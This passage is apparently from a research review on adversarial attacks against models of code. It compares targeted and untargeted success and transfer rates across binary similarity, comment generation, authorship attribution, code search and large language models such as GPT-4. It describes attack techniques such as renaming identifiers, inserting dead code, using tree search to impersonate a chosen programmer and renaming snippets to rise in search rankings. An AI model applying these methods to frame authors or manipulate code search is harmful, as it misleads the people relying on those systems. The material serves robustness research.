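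Every function in the pool comes in four versions, produced by two compilers with two settings each. An untargeted attack tries to push the altered function's four versions out of the top ten results, while a targeted attack tries to bring the four versions of another, chosen function into the top ten. Each version that ends up where intended counts as a quarter of a success. With a pool of 128 functions, the average success rate was 95.81% for untargeted attacks and 57.06% for targeted ones. The rates fall to 92.76% and 39.88% if an attack must succeed on all four versions to count.

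Some of these successes would have happened without the attack. On the same quarter-point scale, the unedited functions already met the untargeted condition 14% of the time and the targeted condition 7% of the time. Capozzi and colleagues also applied random edits for the same number of rounds, without using the model's scores as feedback.

| Model | Untargeted attack | Untargeted, random edits | Targeted attack | Targeted, random edits |
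|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 93.0% | 67.8% | 48.3% | 6.7% |
| GMN | 97.3% | 55.7% | 64.7% | 6.7% |
| Zeek | 95.2% | 79.9% | 26.1% | 8.7% |
| BinFinder | 93.8% | 17.9% | 89.0% | 7.3% |
| SAFE | 98.3% | 45.9% | 64.8% | 8.6% |
| jTrans | 96.0% | 49.7% | 45.3% | 9.9% |
| Trex | 96.2% | 31.7% | 54.9% | 6.4% |
| PalmTree | 96.7% | 53.2% | 63.6% | 6.1% |
| Average | 95.8% | 50.2% | 57.1% | 7.5% |

Random edits raise the untargeted rate from 14% to 50% but barely change the targeted rate. The crafted attack beats random edits by 46 points when untargeted and 50 points when targeted, so the 39-point gap disappears when measured this way. This comparison is a little unfair to the untargeted attack, which could not have gained more than 50 points, but it suggests that much of the direct gap on these models comes from how easily any edit disturbs them.

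The models differ widely. Zeek fails to match a function after random edits 80% of the time, but an attacker can make it match a chosen function only 26% of the time. Random edits seldom affect BinFinder, yet targeted attacks on it succeed almost as often as untargeted ones. Zeek represents code through hashes, and a small change to a hash's input gives an unrelated output. That may be why Zeek's results are easy to change but hard to control. Capozzi and colleagues attribute BinFinder's weakness to features, such as constants, that inserted code changes heavily.

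A larger pool widens the gap, as a larger sample of authors did for Meng and colleagues. With 512 functions in the pool, the untargeted rate rises to 98.28% and the targeted rate falls to 33.76%. With 1,000, the targeted rate is 25.25%. Here the trained models are the same throughout, so the change must come from the number of competitors in the ranking. In a larger pool, more functions can displace the altered function's own versions, and more can rank above the attacker's target.

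*Adversarial Attacks against Binary Similarity Systems* (Capozzi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, used fixed thresholds instead of rankings. An untargeted attack succeeds if the similarity between the modified function and its original falls from 1 to 0.5 or below, and a targeted attack succeeds if the similarity to the target reaches 0.8. These thresholds are reasonable but not equivalent, and changing either would change the gap.

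In the results for SAFE, a recurrent network, the search method had little effect on untargeted success but a large effect on targeted success. A search that only queried the model succeeded in 91% of untargeted attacks and 61% of targeted ones, a gap of 30 points. A gradient-based search succeeded in 88% and 22%, a gap of more than 65 points.

Untargeted and targeted attacks can also produce edits of different sizes. In the 2023 experiments, successful untargeted attacks with the largest edit allowance inserted between 4 and 11 instructions on average, depending on the model, while targeted ones inserted between 25 and 44. That search stopped as soon as it reached the threshold. The later search kept going and used the best result from all its rounds. With the pool of 128, its attacks that moved all four versions inserted more instructions when untargeted (248 on average) than when targeted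 (153). A program with more inserted code will probably disturb a second model more, whatever the attack's goal, so a comparison of transfer rates may partly reflect when each search stopped.

### The ratio to beat

A transfer experiment would show that targeted attacks are harder to transfer only if the ratio of untargeted to targeted success rates were higher after transfer than before. For renaming on code2vec, the untargeted rate is 2.4 times the average targeted rate before any transfer. If only successful examples transferred, and did so equally often for both goals, the ratio would still be 2.4 afterward. The ratio before transfer is about 1.4 for GGNN and 2.9 for binary similarity with a pool of 512. In the authorship experiments, it ranges from 1 with five authors to 7 with a hundred.

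Direct attacks test only one model, so they cannot show whether the ratio would grow or shrink under transfer. It might grow if reaching a chosen answer depends on peculiarities of the surrogate that the victim lacks. It might shrink if, for instance, the targeted attack relies on associations in the training data, as it seems to for "mergeFrom", while the untargeted attack uses any change that makes the surrogate err.

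The gap in direct attacks has also influenced which experiments researchers run. Dipongkor and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks on authorship models because earlier work had found them more effective than targeted ones. Duan and colleagues also count any wrong label as a success in their classification tasks.

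## Transfer experiments in which any wrong answer counts

Untargeted transfer experiments on code have given conflicting results. One early test found no transfer, while later studies report that from a fifth to well over half of the programs crafted to fool one model also fool another. A high rate may reflect real transfer, or it may only mean that the second model is so fragile that almost any edit of the same kind would have fooled it.

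### An early negative result

Yefet and colleagues looked for transfer between models trained on the same dataset. In the one example they give, they crafted adversarial programs on GNN-FiLM and tested them on GGNN, the other VarMisuse model. They found no significant evidence of transfer and left the question open for discrete domains such as code. They do not report a transfer rate, the number of programs, or whether the attacks were untargeted or targeted.

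The test applied attacks made on GNN-FiLM to GGNN, which should have favoured transfer because GGNN is the easier model to fool. If 1,000 programs had been attacked on GNN-FiLM, about 165 untargeted attacks would have succeeded. GGNN's error rate under random edits is about 4%, so fragility alone would explain about six errors among those 165. A transfer rate of 15% would have produced about 25 errors, which would be hard to miss.

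The result covers only a narrow kind of edit, though. The attack on these models generates strings of letters such as `scsqbhj`, and on GNN-FiLM it takes up to ten gradient steps to find one. A string tuned this closely to one network may not affect another, while a whole word or an extra statement is more likely to affect both.

*A Small Leak Sinks All* cites Yefet and colleagues as finding that perturbations transfer across models in function naming, but they reported no such transfer. The mistake may have arisen because they also use "transfer" to mean that one edit works on several programs.

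### Renamed identifiers in comment writing

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation* reports transfer among five models that write a short comment describing a function. Three are an LSTM (a recurrent network), a Transformer and a graph neural network (GNN). The fourth, CSCG, learns to write comments and code together. The fifth, Rencos, looks up the most similar functions in its training data and uses them to write the comment.

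The attack, called ACCENT, renames identifiers, including the function's name. For each identifier, it finds the five names in the whole dataset that are closest in meaning, tries each one, and keeps the one that most lowers the quality of the surrogate's comment. It then ranks the identifiers and replaces the top two or three. In one example, renaming `bytes` to `toBytes` and `output` to `rawOutput` was enough to garble the comment "get response as byte array".

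The study measures quality by BLEU, a score for how many word sequences the generated comment shares with the programmer's own. It therefore reports an average loss of quality, not the share of programs that fooled the victim. The table, calculated from the published scores, shows the percentage drop in BLEU on Java code when ACCENT replaced up to two identifiers.

| Victim | Crafted on the victim | Crafted on another model, except Rencos | Crafted on Rencos | Random names |
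|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 63% | 49–55% | 43% | 31% |
| Transformer | 70% | 52–57% | 46% | 39% |
| CSCG | 79% | 62–66% | 56% | 44% |
| GNN | 58% | 59–61% | 56% | – |
| Rencos | 8% | about 1.5% | – | – |

Every model except Rencos did nearly as badly on programs crafted against other models as on programs crafted against itself. The GNN did slightly worse on programs crafted against other models. Its result is odd if the attack works by finding weaknesses particular to the surrogate, because an attacker who gets feedback from the GNN should do better against it than one who doesn't.

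ACCENT barely works on Rencos, so the programs crafted on Rencos contain little adversarial effect that could transfer, which makes them an accidental control. They still cut the other models' scores by 43% to 56%. Crafting on a surrogate that ACCENT does fool adds at most 6 to 12 points to this loss, depending on the victim. By this measure, the renaming itself accounts for 77% to 91% of the largest loss that transferred programs caused.

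The random names give a lower estimate, between 57% and 67%. Both controls have flaws. Only about 31% of the randomly renamed programs still compiled, while all of ACCENT's did. The programs crafted on Rencos are not really random, because ACCENT ranks identifiers partly with a separate network, the same one for every surrogate. That shared ranking could itself make the attacks transfer.

On Python, the crafting mattered less. Random names lowered the scores of the LSTM, the Transformer and CSCG by 22% to 24%, while programs crafted on another model (again excluding Rencos) lowered them by 26% to 36%.

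Much of this fragility comes from a reliance on identifier names. When the researchers retrained the Transformer with some identifiers hidden, its BLEU score on adversarial Java programs rose from 13 to 40, close to the 45 it scored on unedited code. The same retraining helped the GNN much less, raising its score from 16 to 20.

### Inserted instructions in compiled code

The evidence for real transfer is better for compiled code. *FuncFooler* (Jia, Tang and colleagues, 2022) attacked three binary similarity models: SAFE, Asm2Vec and jTrans. An attack succeeds when the original function is no longer among the five results most similar to the edited one.

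The attack first finds the blocks of code that every run of the function passes through. It then collects instructions from the functions that the model ranks as least similar, and tests each one by inserting many copies and checking how far the original drops in the ranking. It inserts the most effective instructions into the chosen blocks, one at a time, until the attack succeeds. It repairs any side effects of each insertion, for example by saving a register beforehand and restoring it afterwards. The function may grow by at most 20%.

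Direct attacks reduced the models' accuracy from 100% to below 9%. Jia and colleagues then tested only the programs that had fooled one model on the other two, so their transfer rates are conditional on that first success. The published figures are between 43% and 60%. Jia and colleagues describe them as the victim's accuracy, but also conclude that programs crafted on jTrans transfer best, which fits better if the figures are the share of programs that fooled the victim. On either reading, between 40% and 60% of the programs transferred.

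Jia and colleagues ran a random-edit control for direct attacks on Asm2Vec, but not for the transfer test. When they inserted random instructions in the same blocks as the attack, Asm2Vec failed on 7% of functions in one benchmark and 10% in the other. With well-chosen instructions in random places, it failed on 17% and 15%. The random edits had the same length limit as the attack and could also continue until something worked. A program crafted on another model gets only one try against Asm2Vec, so the control, if anything, overstates how often random edits would succeed in the transfer test. Transferred programs still succeed at least 40% of the time, so Asm2Vec's sensitivity to random instructions would explain at most about a quarter of those successes.

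This estimate applies only to Asm2Vec. In tests by Capozzi and colleagues, random edits succeeded 46% of the time against SAFE and 50% against jTrans. These edits were much heavier than FuncFooler's, but the two models may still be fragile enough to explain more of the transfer.

This attack may transfer because the inserted instructions come from functions that do something unrelated. A model that represents a function by its instructions could plausibly produce a different representation when they are added, so the attacker doesn't need to exploit anything peculiar to the surrogate.

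### From a small model to large language models

Zhang and colleagues tested whether programs crafted to fool a small function-naming model also fool large language models. They used the attack from *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs Using Optimized Obfuscations* (Srikant, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which jointly chooses which places in the program to change and which word to put in each.

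Let the program consist of tokens P₁ to Pₙ, each written as a one-hot vector over the vocabulary. For each place i, the variable zᵢ is 1 if the attacker changes that place and 0 if she leaves it alone, and uᵢ is the one-hot vector of the new token. The edited program is then

P'ᵢ = (1 − zᵢ) Pᵢ + zᵢ uᵢ, with z₁ + … + zₙ ≤ k,

where k is the number of places she may change. A place can be an existing name, which she replaces everywhere it occurs, or a spot where she can insert a print statement or a dead branch. She looks for the z and u that make the correct answer least likely, so the attack is untargeted.

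There are too many combinations to try them all, so Srikant and colleagues let z and u take values between 0 and 1, follow the gradient, and then treat the resulting values as probabilities from which they sample a program. Optimizing z and u in turn worked better than optimizing both at once. They also smooth the loss by averaging it over small random shifts, because it changes too abruptly for its gradients to be reliable. On a seq2seq model (a network that turns one sequence of tokens into another), their best version succeeded about one and a half times as often as the earlier attack by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, which picks the places at random.

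Zhang and colleagues ran this attack on a seq2seq model with 48 million parameters. They took 1,000 Python functions that the model had named correctly, changed at most five places in each, and gave all 1,000 edited functions to the language models, including those that had not fooled the seq2seq model. Each language model chose from 500 names, and the error rates below cover only the functions that it had named correctly before the edits.

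| Model | Named correctly before the edits | Errors after the edits |
|---|---|---|
| seq2seq (surrogate) | 100% | 44.76% |
| GPT-4 | 67% | 21.04% |
| Claude-2 | 59.6% | 22.99% |
| Claude-Instant-1 | 47.4% | 25.11% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.7% | 29.49% |
| CodeLlama | 9% | 53.33% |

The figure for CodeLlama is based on only 90 functions. CodeLlama tended to explain the code at length instead of giving a name, and Zhang and colleagues advise against relying on its results.

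Without a random-edit control, these rates don't show how much the crafting contributed. Zhang and colleagues could have estimated this roughly by comparing GPT-4's error rate on the programs where the attack succeeded on the surrogate with its error rate on the 55% where it failed, but they don't report the two groups separately. If the rates were equal, success on the surrogate wouldn't predict success on GPT-4. If the attack misled GPT-4 only where it had succeeded on the surrogate, GPT-4's error rate on those programs would be about 47%, assuming that the surrogate's successes are as common among the functions GPT-4 can name as among all the programs.

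Their experiments with defences offer some indirect evidence. They had GPT-4 write an instruction to remove added print statements and dead code and restore the original names, then put this instruction in the prompt. GPT-4 then made errors on 3.9% of the edited programs and 5.0% of the unedited ones, and GPT-3.5 on 6.1% and 5.7%. With this instruction, the edits had no measurable effect on either model. The original errors probably came from clutter that the models could disregard once the prompt pointed it out, which looks more like fragility than a deep flaw shared with the seq2seq model.

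The 5.0% matters because GPT-4 had named all of those unedited functions correctly under the original prompt. With two other defensive prompts, which the researchers wrote by hand, it misnamed about 8% of them. If changing the instructions alone can alter this many answers, some of the 21% may reflect answers that were already unstable.

In another test, the language models could answer "I don't know". GPT-3.5 did so for 28% of all unedited functions, but for 83% of the edited versions of functions that it had named correctly. This suggests that the edits made the code harder for GPT-3.5 to interpret, without necessarily making it resemble some other function. GPT-4 never used the option in either case, so its results don't support the same conclusion.

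All of these language models date from 2023 or earlier, and much more capable ones have since replaced them. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often transfer from a small model would happen today, though they are still evidence about whether it is possible.

### Attacks that consult the victim

Some studies present their results as transfer although the attacker keeps querying the victim model. In *A Practical Black-box Attack on Source Code Authorship Identification Classifiers*, Liu, Ji and colleagues tested an attack called SCAD on classifiers trained to recognize 1,600 programmers. The attacker trains a substitute network on the victim model's labels, then uses the substitute's gradients to choose among 37 kinds of edit, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop or wrapping a library call in a new function.

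So far this is a transfer attack, but SCAD then submits the edited program to the victim. If the victim's answer hasn't changed, SCAD edits the program further and tries again until it succeeds or reaches a limit. The victim returns only a label, without a confidence score, but the attacker can use the label to decide when to stop. The reported rates therefore reflect both transfer and direct search.

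The headline misclassification rate, above 30%, is the minimum over several goals, including the harder one of imitating a particular person. For untargeted attacks alone, the rate was above 60% against all six classifiers, and it rose as the substitute model's training set shared more programmers with the victim's.

As a control, Liu and colleagues applied random edits to 100 programs and got a misclassification rate of 12.6%. Applying every kind of edit at once raised it to 22.5%. They do not describe checking these edits repeatedly against the victim model. If each random attempt had an independent 12.6% chance of success, at least one of seven would succeed 61% of the time. Attempts on the same program are not independent, so random edits would need more than seven attempts to reach that rate, but the control is still too weak to show how much the substitute model contributed.

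Quiring and colleagues ran a test closer to pure transfer, crafting programs on a substitute with the same features and architecture as the victim. Liu and colleagues report that, among 204 programmers, the victim attributed 52% of these programs to the wrong author, compared with 99% when the attacker could read the victim's scores. When Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison, the rate fell by less, from 89% to 71%. Among 1,600 programmers, it fell from 75% to 62%. A substitute this similar to the victim is close to the best case for transfer, and these tests also lack a matching random-edit control.

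*A Small Leak Sinks All* also combines several kinds of attack. Its method, HABITAT, uses six insertions:

- a branch that never runs
- a loop that never runs
- an unused variable
- a function that nothing calls
- a comment
- a statement that prints an empty string

HABITAT first finds the three places in a program where hiding the code would most change the surrogate's internal representation. At each place, it chooses an insertion with a bandit algorithm, named after the slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that a gambler has to choose between. The algorithm has to balance insertions that have worked well so far against ones it has hardly tried. It picks the insertion with the highest value of

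Q + α √(2 ln t / N),

where Q is the insertion's estimated value, N is how often the algorithm has tried it, t is the total number of tries, and α sets how much to explore. The second term is large for insertions with few tries and shrinks as N grows.

HABITAT's bandit algorithm chooses insertions using a reward that grows with the change in the attacked model's internal representation and includes a bonus when the model's answer changes. The tests on CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder, three small models of code, are therefore direct attacks. They include a control with random insertions, which succeeded about two thirds as often as HABITAT's basic version on authorship (17% against 26% on average) and half as often on defect detection (12% against 24%).

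CodeTAE, an earlier transfer attack, had a transfer rate of about 11% on each task, lower than random insertions in both comparisons. Without a control, a published rate of that size would be weak evidence that an attack works.

HABITAT can also use what it learned from attacking one model to guide its attack on another. On defect detection this made almost no difference, though it should help if models share weaknesses. Against CodeT5, the success rate averaged 41.7% without guidance, 40.9% with guidance from CodeBERT, 37.3% with guidance from UniXcoder, and 42.2% with guidance from both. Against UniXcoder, all three kinds of guidance lowered the average slightly.

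### The 64% success rate on code language models

*A Small Leak Sinks All* is best known for a success rate of up to 64% against the code language models CodeLlama-7B, StarCoder and StarCoder2-3B. The adversarial programs came from attacks on the three small models. The attacks are described as targeted, but any wrong label counts as a success.

The researchers showed each victim model the original and edited versions of a program and asked whether the two were functionally equivalent, with instructions to ignore comments and code that never runs. They counted the attack as successful if the victim answered no. The attacker had crafted the programs for different tasks, such as identifying who wrote the code or whether it had a defect.

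| Victim | Judged different, authorship programs | Judged different, defect programs |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 17–42% | 56–65% |
| StarCoder | 7–10% | 3–9% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 7–16% | 16–26% |

The ranges cover the three surrogates. Since the correct answer is supposed to be "equivalent" every time, a model that guessed at random would score about 50%, and one that always answered "equivalent" would score 0%. CodeLlama's rates on the defect programs are not far from the 50% expected from guessing, and StarCoder's apparent robustness could come from a tendency to answer "equivalent". Ruling out these explanations would require both pairs of programs that really differ and pairs with random edits, but the researchers report neither.

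A further problem is that one of the six insertions prints an empty string, which in Python still outputs a blank line. The victims had no instruction to ignore output, so "different" would arguably be the correct answer for such a pair.

The surrogates were also poor at detecting defects. Before any attack, CodeBERT was 58% accurate, CodeT5 59% and UniXcoder 44%, on a task with two possible answers. The 64% comes from programs crafted on UniXcoder. Because UniXcoder was so close to guessing, an edit that changes its answer is weak evidence of a flaw that other models would share, so the 64% should not be read as a transfer rate.

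### Whether models are weak in the same places

The same study's more useful result comes from 100 programs in the authorship data, for which the researchers measured how important each position was to each model. For most pairs of models, the correlation between these importance scores was below 0.1, so the positions that matter most to one model are nearly unrelated to those that matter most to another.

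The types of insertion that were harmful were more similar across the models. Branches and loops that never run were effective against all three small models, although each model's vulnerabilities differed. Such loops made up 53% of the insertions in successful attacks on UniXcoder, which resisted comments and print statements, while CodeBERT was about equally vulnerable to all six types. The researchers conclude that the type of insertion is a dominant factor in transfer and that its position is not.

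Their other measurements are harder to interpret. They found that CodeLlama gives 48% of its attention to tokens within five places of each other, compared with 33% for CodeBERT and 3% for CodeT5, but they did not test whether this affects transfer. They also found that CodeT5's internal vectors were much closer to CodeLlama's (a distance of 3.6) than CodeBERT's were (21.8), which they think partly explains why attacks transfer between those two designs. But the first number in one model's vector has no particular relation to the first number in another's, so these distances may reflect little more than how long each model's vectors are. The distances also don't predict the results consistently. Programs crafted on CodeT5 did better against CodeLlama than those crafted on CodeBERT for the authorship data (42% against 17%), but slightly worse for the defect data (56% against 58%).

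The low agreement on positions suggests how an untargeted attack can succeed on a second model with little real transfer. The attacker places a dead branch where it most disturbs the surrogate, but that position is close to arbitrary for the victim. If the victim is fragile enough, it errs anyway, much as it would with a dead branch in a random spot. This would also fit the comment-writing models, where most of the damage came from renaming itself.

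FuncFooler instead picks the blocks that every run of the program must pass through, which are the same whichever model the attacker uses. That may be why its programs beat random insertions by so much on Asm2Vec. By contrast, the character strings that failed to transfer from GNN-FiLM to GGNN depended entirely on the surrogate's gradients. These few studies tentatively suggest that untargeted edits transfer best when they exploit something in the code itself. For GPT-4 and the other language models in the function-naming test, the share of the 21% due to transfer is unknown and could be anything from nearly none to most of it.

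## Transfer experiments in which the attacker chooses the outcome

Successful targeted transfer is easier to interpret than successful untargeted transfer, because even a fragile victim model seldom outputs the attacker's chosen answer by chance. In the clearest example, an attack on authorship attribution made a classifier label a particular programmer as the code's author without querying that classifier.

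### Impersonation through a substitute model

Quiring and colleagues look for a sequence of transformations that makes the classifier attribute the program to an author they choose. They can't follow gradients, because there is no general way to turn a change in the classifier's features back into source code. Trying one transformation at a time and keeping the best also works badly, since a single transformation often doesn't change the classifier's score. They therefore use Monte-Carlo tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo also used. Each node of the tree is a version of the program, and each branch is a transformation. The search picks a node that looks promising or has hardly been explored, tries several sequences of up to five transformations from there, and passes the resulting scores back up the tree. After a set number of rounds, it applies the transformation with the best average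 score and starts again from the new version. It stops when the classifier attributes the program to the chosen author, when the scores stop improving, or when it reaches a limit.

With direct access to the classifier's scores, the untargeted attack succeeded 99% of the time against both attribution methods. Impersonation succeeded 77% of the time against the random forest and 81% against the neural network. These two rates come from 380 pairs of attacker and target, formed from a random sample of 20 of the 204 programmers, with eight programs per pair. The attacker had two files by the target. Without those files, the rates fell to 71% and 69%.

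Impersonation also needed more thorough edits. Changing a few features, for instance by adding include statements, was often enough to hide an author from the random forest, but such small changes did not work when the attacker had to imitate a specific author. In one example, the search made one contestant's program pass for another's by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, moving a declaration out of the loop, adding a type alias and replacing C++ output with the older `printf`.

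For the transfer test, Quiring and colleagues divided the training files into two separate sets with three files per author. They trained the victim on one set and a substitute on the other, then ran the impersonation attack on the substitute alone. Of the impersonations that fooled the substitute, 79% also fooled the victim. Of all attempts, 52% fooled the victim.

This 52% is an impersonation rate, so it is directly comparable with the 77%, not the 99%. Liu, Ji and colleagues treat it as a rate of wrong attributions in their paper on the SCAD attack.

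If both percentages refer to the same set of attempts, and every program that failed on the substitute also failed on the victim, the attack succeeded on the substitute about 66% of the time (0.52/0.79). If a tenth of the programs that failed on the substitute had worked on the victim, the figure would be about 61%.

The substitute and the victim have the same design and equally small training sets, so a direct attack on the victim would presumably also have succeeded about 66% of the time. On that assumption, the smaller training sets account for about 11 points of the fall from 77% to 52%, and the loss of access to the victim accounts for about 14.

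The 52% is far above chance, which is at most about 0.5% with 203 wrong authors. So fragility can't explain the result, even though the test had no random-edit control.

The experiment still favoured the attacker. The victim was a random forest, not a neural network, and the substitute used the same features and learning method, both of which an attacker facing a secret classifier would have to guess. Quiring and colleagues ran no untargeted attack through the substitute, so their results don't show which goal transfers better. But an untargeted attack could at best have carried over 100% of its successes, so transfer could have multiplied its existing lead over the targeted attack by at most 1.27 (1/0.79) in this setting.

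### Imitating a style without consulting a model

Li and colleagues impersonated programmers without using a model. Their attack compares the attacker's program with two files by the target programmer on 23 coding habits, such as naming convention, where variables are declared, loop type and nesting depth. For numerical habits, it takes the target's average. For the others, it lists the options the target uses, from most to least frequent. It then rewrites the attacker's program wherever it differs from the target's habits. In one example, the target nested code less deeply than the attacker, so the attack split the main function in two.

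The imitation takes 1.5 seconds per program, compared with about 40 minutes for the tree search, which has to query the classifier repeatedly. Since it uses no surrogate, it isn't a transfer attack in the strict sense. It is still a useful comparison for transfer attacks because it shows how often an attacker can get a chosen answer from an unknown model just by imitating the target's habits.

The untargeted attack imitates whichever author requires changing the most lines. Li and colleagues tested both the untargeted and targeted attacks on two neural networks, DL-CAIS and PbNN. DL-CAIS works from words and symbols in the code, and passes the features its network has learned to a random forest, which makes the final choice of author. PbNN uses paths through the syntax tree, as code2vec does. The random changes in the last column set each habit to an arbitrary value.

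| Dataset and victim | Authors | Targeted: imitation | Untargeted: hiding | Untargeted: random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Jam, C++: DL-CAIS | 204 | 43.9% | 94.8% | 77.9% |
| Code Jam, C++: PbNN | 204 | 36.8% | 95.0% | 84.0% |
| GitHub, C: DL-CAIS | 67 | 24.3% | 75.0% | 41.4% |
| GitHub, C: PbNN | 67 | 18.4% | 42.7% | 38.0% |
| Code Jam, Java: DL-CAIS | 74 | 17.7% | 66.3% | 45.7% |
| Code Jam, Java: PbNN | 74 | 21.0% | 60.3% | 57.1% |
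| GitHub, Java: DL-CAIS | 40 | 45.1% | 45.0% | 42.3% |
| GitHub, Java: PbNN | 40 | 74.6% | 64.5% | 55.7% |

On average, hiding succeeded 68% of the time and imitation 35%. This 33-point gap is slightly smaller than the 36.8 points the paper reports, because its average also includes attacks that query the victim.

Random changes succeeded 55% of the time, so choosing the edits carefully added only 13 points to the untargeted rate. The paper has no such control for the targeted attack, but chance would produce a match with the chosen author at most 0.5% to 2.6% of the time, depending on the number of authors. Careful choice therefore accounts for nearly all of the targeted attack's 35% success rate. The untargeted attack succeeds more often mostly because these classifiers easily misattribute code after it is changed, much as in the direct attacks on binary similarity models.

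The usual order does not hold on the GitHub Java data. Against PbNN, imitation produced the chosen label more often than hiding caused any error. The targeted rate also includes programs that the classifier had misclassified before the attack, but PbNN was right about 95% of these programs, so the correction is small. Even if every misclassified program counted as a successful imitation, the targeted rate among the rest would still be roughly 73%. For DL-CAIS, which was right about 88% of the time, the corrected rate could be higher or lower than the untargeted rate.

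The rule of picking the author who requires the most edits worked badly on this dataset. An attacker who only wanted to hide could have done better by imitating a random author, so the result doesn't mean that getting a model to name a chosen author is easier than getting it to name any wrong one.

Having more authors to choose from didn't make imitation harder here, unlike in the attacks by Meng and colleagues on compiled programs. Targeted success rates were about twice as high with 204 C++ authors as with 74 Java authors, though the comparison is loose because the datasets differ in language and in many other ways. A longer list of authors may hinder this attack less because it copies the target's habits and doesn't have to search for changes that lead to one particular author among many.

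The imitation doesn't use either classifier, so both received essentially the same rewritten programs. On the GitHub Java data, 45% of attempts fooled DL-CAIS and 75% fooled PbNN. These rates add up to almost 120%, so at least about a fifth of the attempts must have made both classifiers output the same chosen author. Li and colleagues don't report the actual overlap, which would have directly measured how often two models assign the same target label.

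This study uses the C++ data that Quiring and colleagues collected. On these data, imitation without a model reached its target in 37% to 44% of attempts, compared with 52% for crafting on a substitute. The victims and training sets differ, but the closeness of the figures suggests that much of the transfer from the substitute was ordinary imitation of style, and that the substitute may have been needed only for the rest.

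The gap also depends on how many edits the attacker may make. Li and colleagues repeated the tree-search attack, with access to the victim, on DL-CAIS and the C++ data:

| Transformations allowed | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8% | 45.2% |
| 3 | 22.2% | 87.7% |
| 5 | 38.8% | 90.5% |

The untargeted attack succeeded almost eight times as often as the targeted attack with one transformation, and a little over twice as often with five. Even with five, the direct targeted attack reached its target less often than the imitation attack, which did not use the victim model and had no limit on its edits. As on code2vec, weaker edits reduced the success of the targeted attack more than that of the untargeted attack.

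How well imitation works also depends on the victim model's training data. Li and colleagues retrained the classifiers on programs that imitate other authors but are labeled with their real author. For DL-CAIS on the C++ data, targeted success then fell from 44% to 3% and untargeted success from 95% to 15%. Untargeted attacks succeeded about twice as often as targeted ones before retraining and five times as often afterward.

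Some attacks assume no knowledge of the victim's design but still depend on its outputs. *SHIELD* (Abuhamad, Jung and colleagues, 2023) inserts code that never runs and adjusts it by repeatedly querying the victim and reading its confidence in each author, which makes it a direct attack. Against six attribution methods, its untargeted attack succeeded at least 98.5% of the time (the survey *Security of Language Models for Code* gives 95.5%).

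The targeted rates, between 66% and 88%, depended on what the attacker knew and on whom she had to imitate:

- With no code by the target, the six averages ranged from 67% to 78%.
- With two samples of the target's code, they ranged from 77% to 82%.
- When the attacker imitated the programmer whose style was already closest to her own, they ranged from 81% to 88%.

The 88% figure therefore applies to a target chosen for convenience and is weak evidence of how well the attack could frame a particular person. With small edits, the untargeted attack again succeeded more often than the targeted one. Inserting two lines caused an error more than 92% of the time for every method, but caused attribution to the chosen author only 50% of the time on average, even though the targeted attack had 50 queries at each step and the untargeted attack had 20.

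Abuhamad and colleagues also printed a table for each method showing which programmers could pass for which others. The tables for three of the six methods are identical in every cell, which looks like a printing error, so we can't use the tables to determine whether different methods have the same easy targets.

### Moving a snippet towards a chosen query

In code search, the attacker's target is a query, and she can read it and reuse its words. Wang and colleagues renamed the variables and functions in an irrelevant snippet to make the search model's vector for the snippet more similar to its vector for the query, which moves the snippet up the ranking.

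One example is a Python function that writes a table of astronomical data to a file. The query is "fastest way to load data". The attack renamed the function `load_fast` and its first argument `data`, but the function still writes a file. Its similarity to the query rose from 0.26 to 0.68 on CodeT5+, the surrogate, and from 0.02 to 0.47 on Nomic-embed-code, a model about 60 times larger.

The attack replaces names piece by piece, using the tokens into which the surrogate splits text. For each old token t, it looks for the new token t' with the highest value of

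(e(t') − e(t)) · G + α max e(q) · e(t').

Here e(t) is the surrogate's vector for a token, and G is the gradient of the similarity, summed over every occurrence of t in the name. The first term estimates how much the replacement would raise the similarity on the surrogate. The second term is larger for tokens close to some token q of the query, and Wang and colleagues set its weight, α, to 0.1. New names must also keep the style of the old ones, such as underscores or capitals. The attack runs for five rounds and keeps the best version, or the original if no version improved on it.

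Wang and colleagues tried to raise the similarity between a query and an irrelevant snippet in 20,000 such pairs, half in Python and half in C++. The surrogates were CodeT5+ and OASIS, which has 1.5 billion parameters. When a snippet's similarity to its query rose on the surrogate, it also rose on the other model in at least 95.7% of cases for every pair of models. Across all snippets, the lowest rate was 93.6%.

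They then tested whether the renamed snippets displaced correct search results. For each query, they attacked 10% of the irrelevant snippets in a pool of about 500, using CodeT5+ as the surrogate. They measured search quality by mean reciprocal rank, the average over all queries of 1 divided by the rank of the correct snippet. The table gives this measure, the average rise in similarity across the 20,000 pairs, and the normal gap in similarity between a correct snippet and an irrelevant one, all multiplied by 100.

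| Language and model | Rise in similarity | Normal gap | Rank score before | Rank score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python: CodeT5+ (surrogate) | 38.9 | 33.6 | 74.1 | 1.8 |
| Python: OASIS | 18.2 | 21.4 | 80.6 | 6.0 |
| Python: Nomic-embed-code | 39.3 | 39.8 | 83.03 | 5.95 |
| Python: Voyage-code-3 | 27.1 | 33.6 | 87.1 | 9.5 |
| C++: CodeT5+ (surrogate) | 26.6 | 27.1 | 58.8 | 2.2 |
| C++: OASIS | 13.1 | 31.2 | 86.5 | 66.0 |
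| C++: Nomic-embed-code | 24.7 | 48.3 | 86.2 | 56.0 |
| C++: Voyage-code-3 | 14.0 | 33.9 | 86.9 | 61.3 |

On Python, the attack harmed the other models nearly as much as the surrogate. On C++, the surrogate's search performance collapsed, while the others lost only 21 to 30 points. The second and third columns account for most of this difference. On the other models, the average renamed Python snippet closed 81% to 99% of the normal gap, but the average C++ snippet closed only 41% to 51%. Renaming almost always raised similarity in both languages, but in C++ it often raised it too little for the snippet to outrank the correct result.

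### Rising similarity and a chosen label

A classifier that predicts the label t has ranked t above every other label. A rise in similarity is a much weaker result, because the snippet may still rank far below the correct one. A random renaming might also raise the similarity by chance about half of the time, though Wang and colleagues didn't run this control. Their figure of over 95% therefore isn't comparable to the 52% for impersonation.

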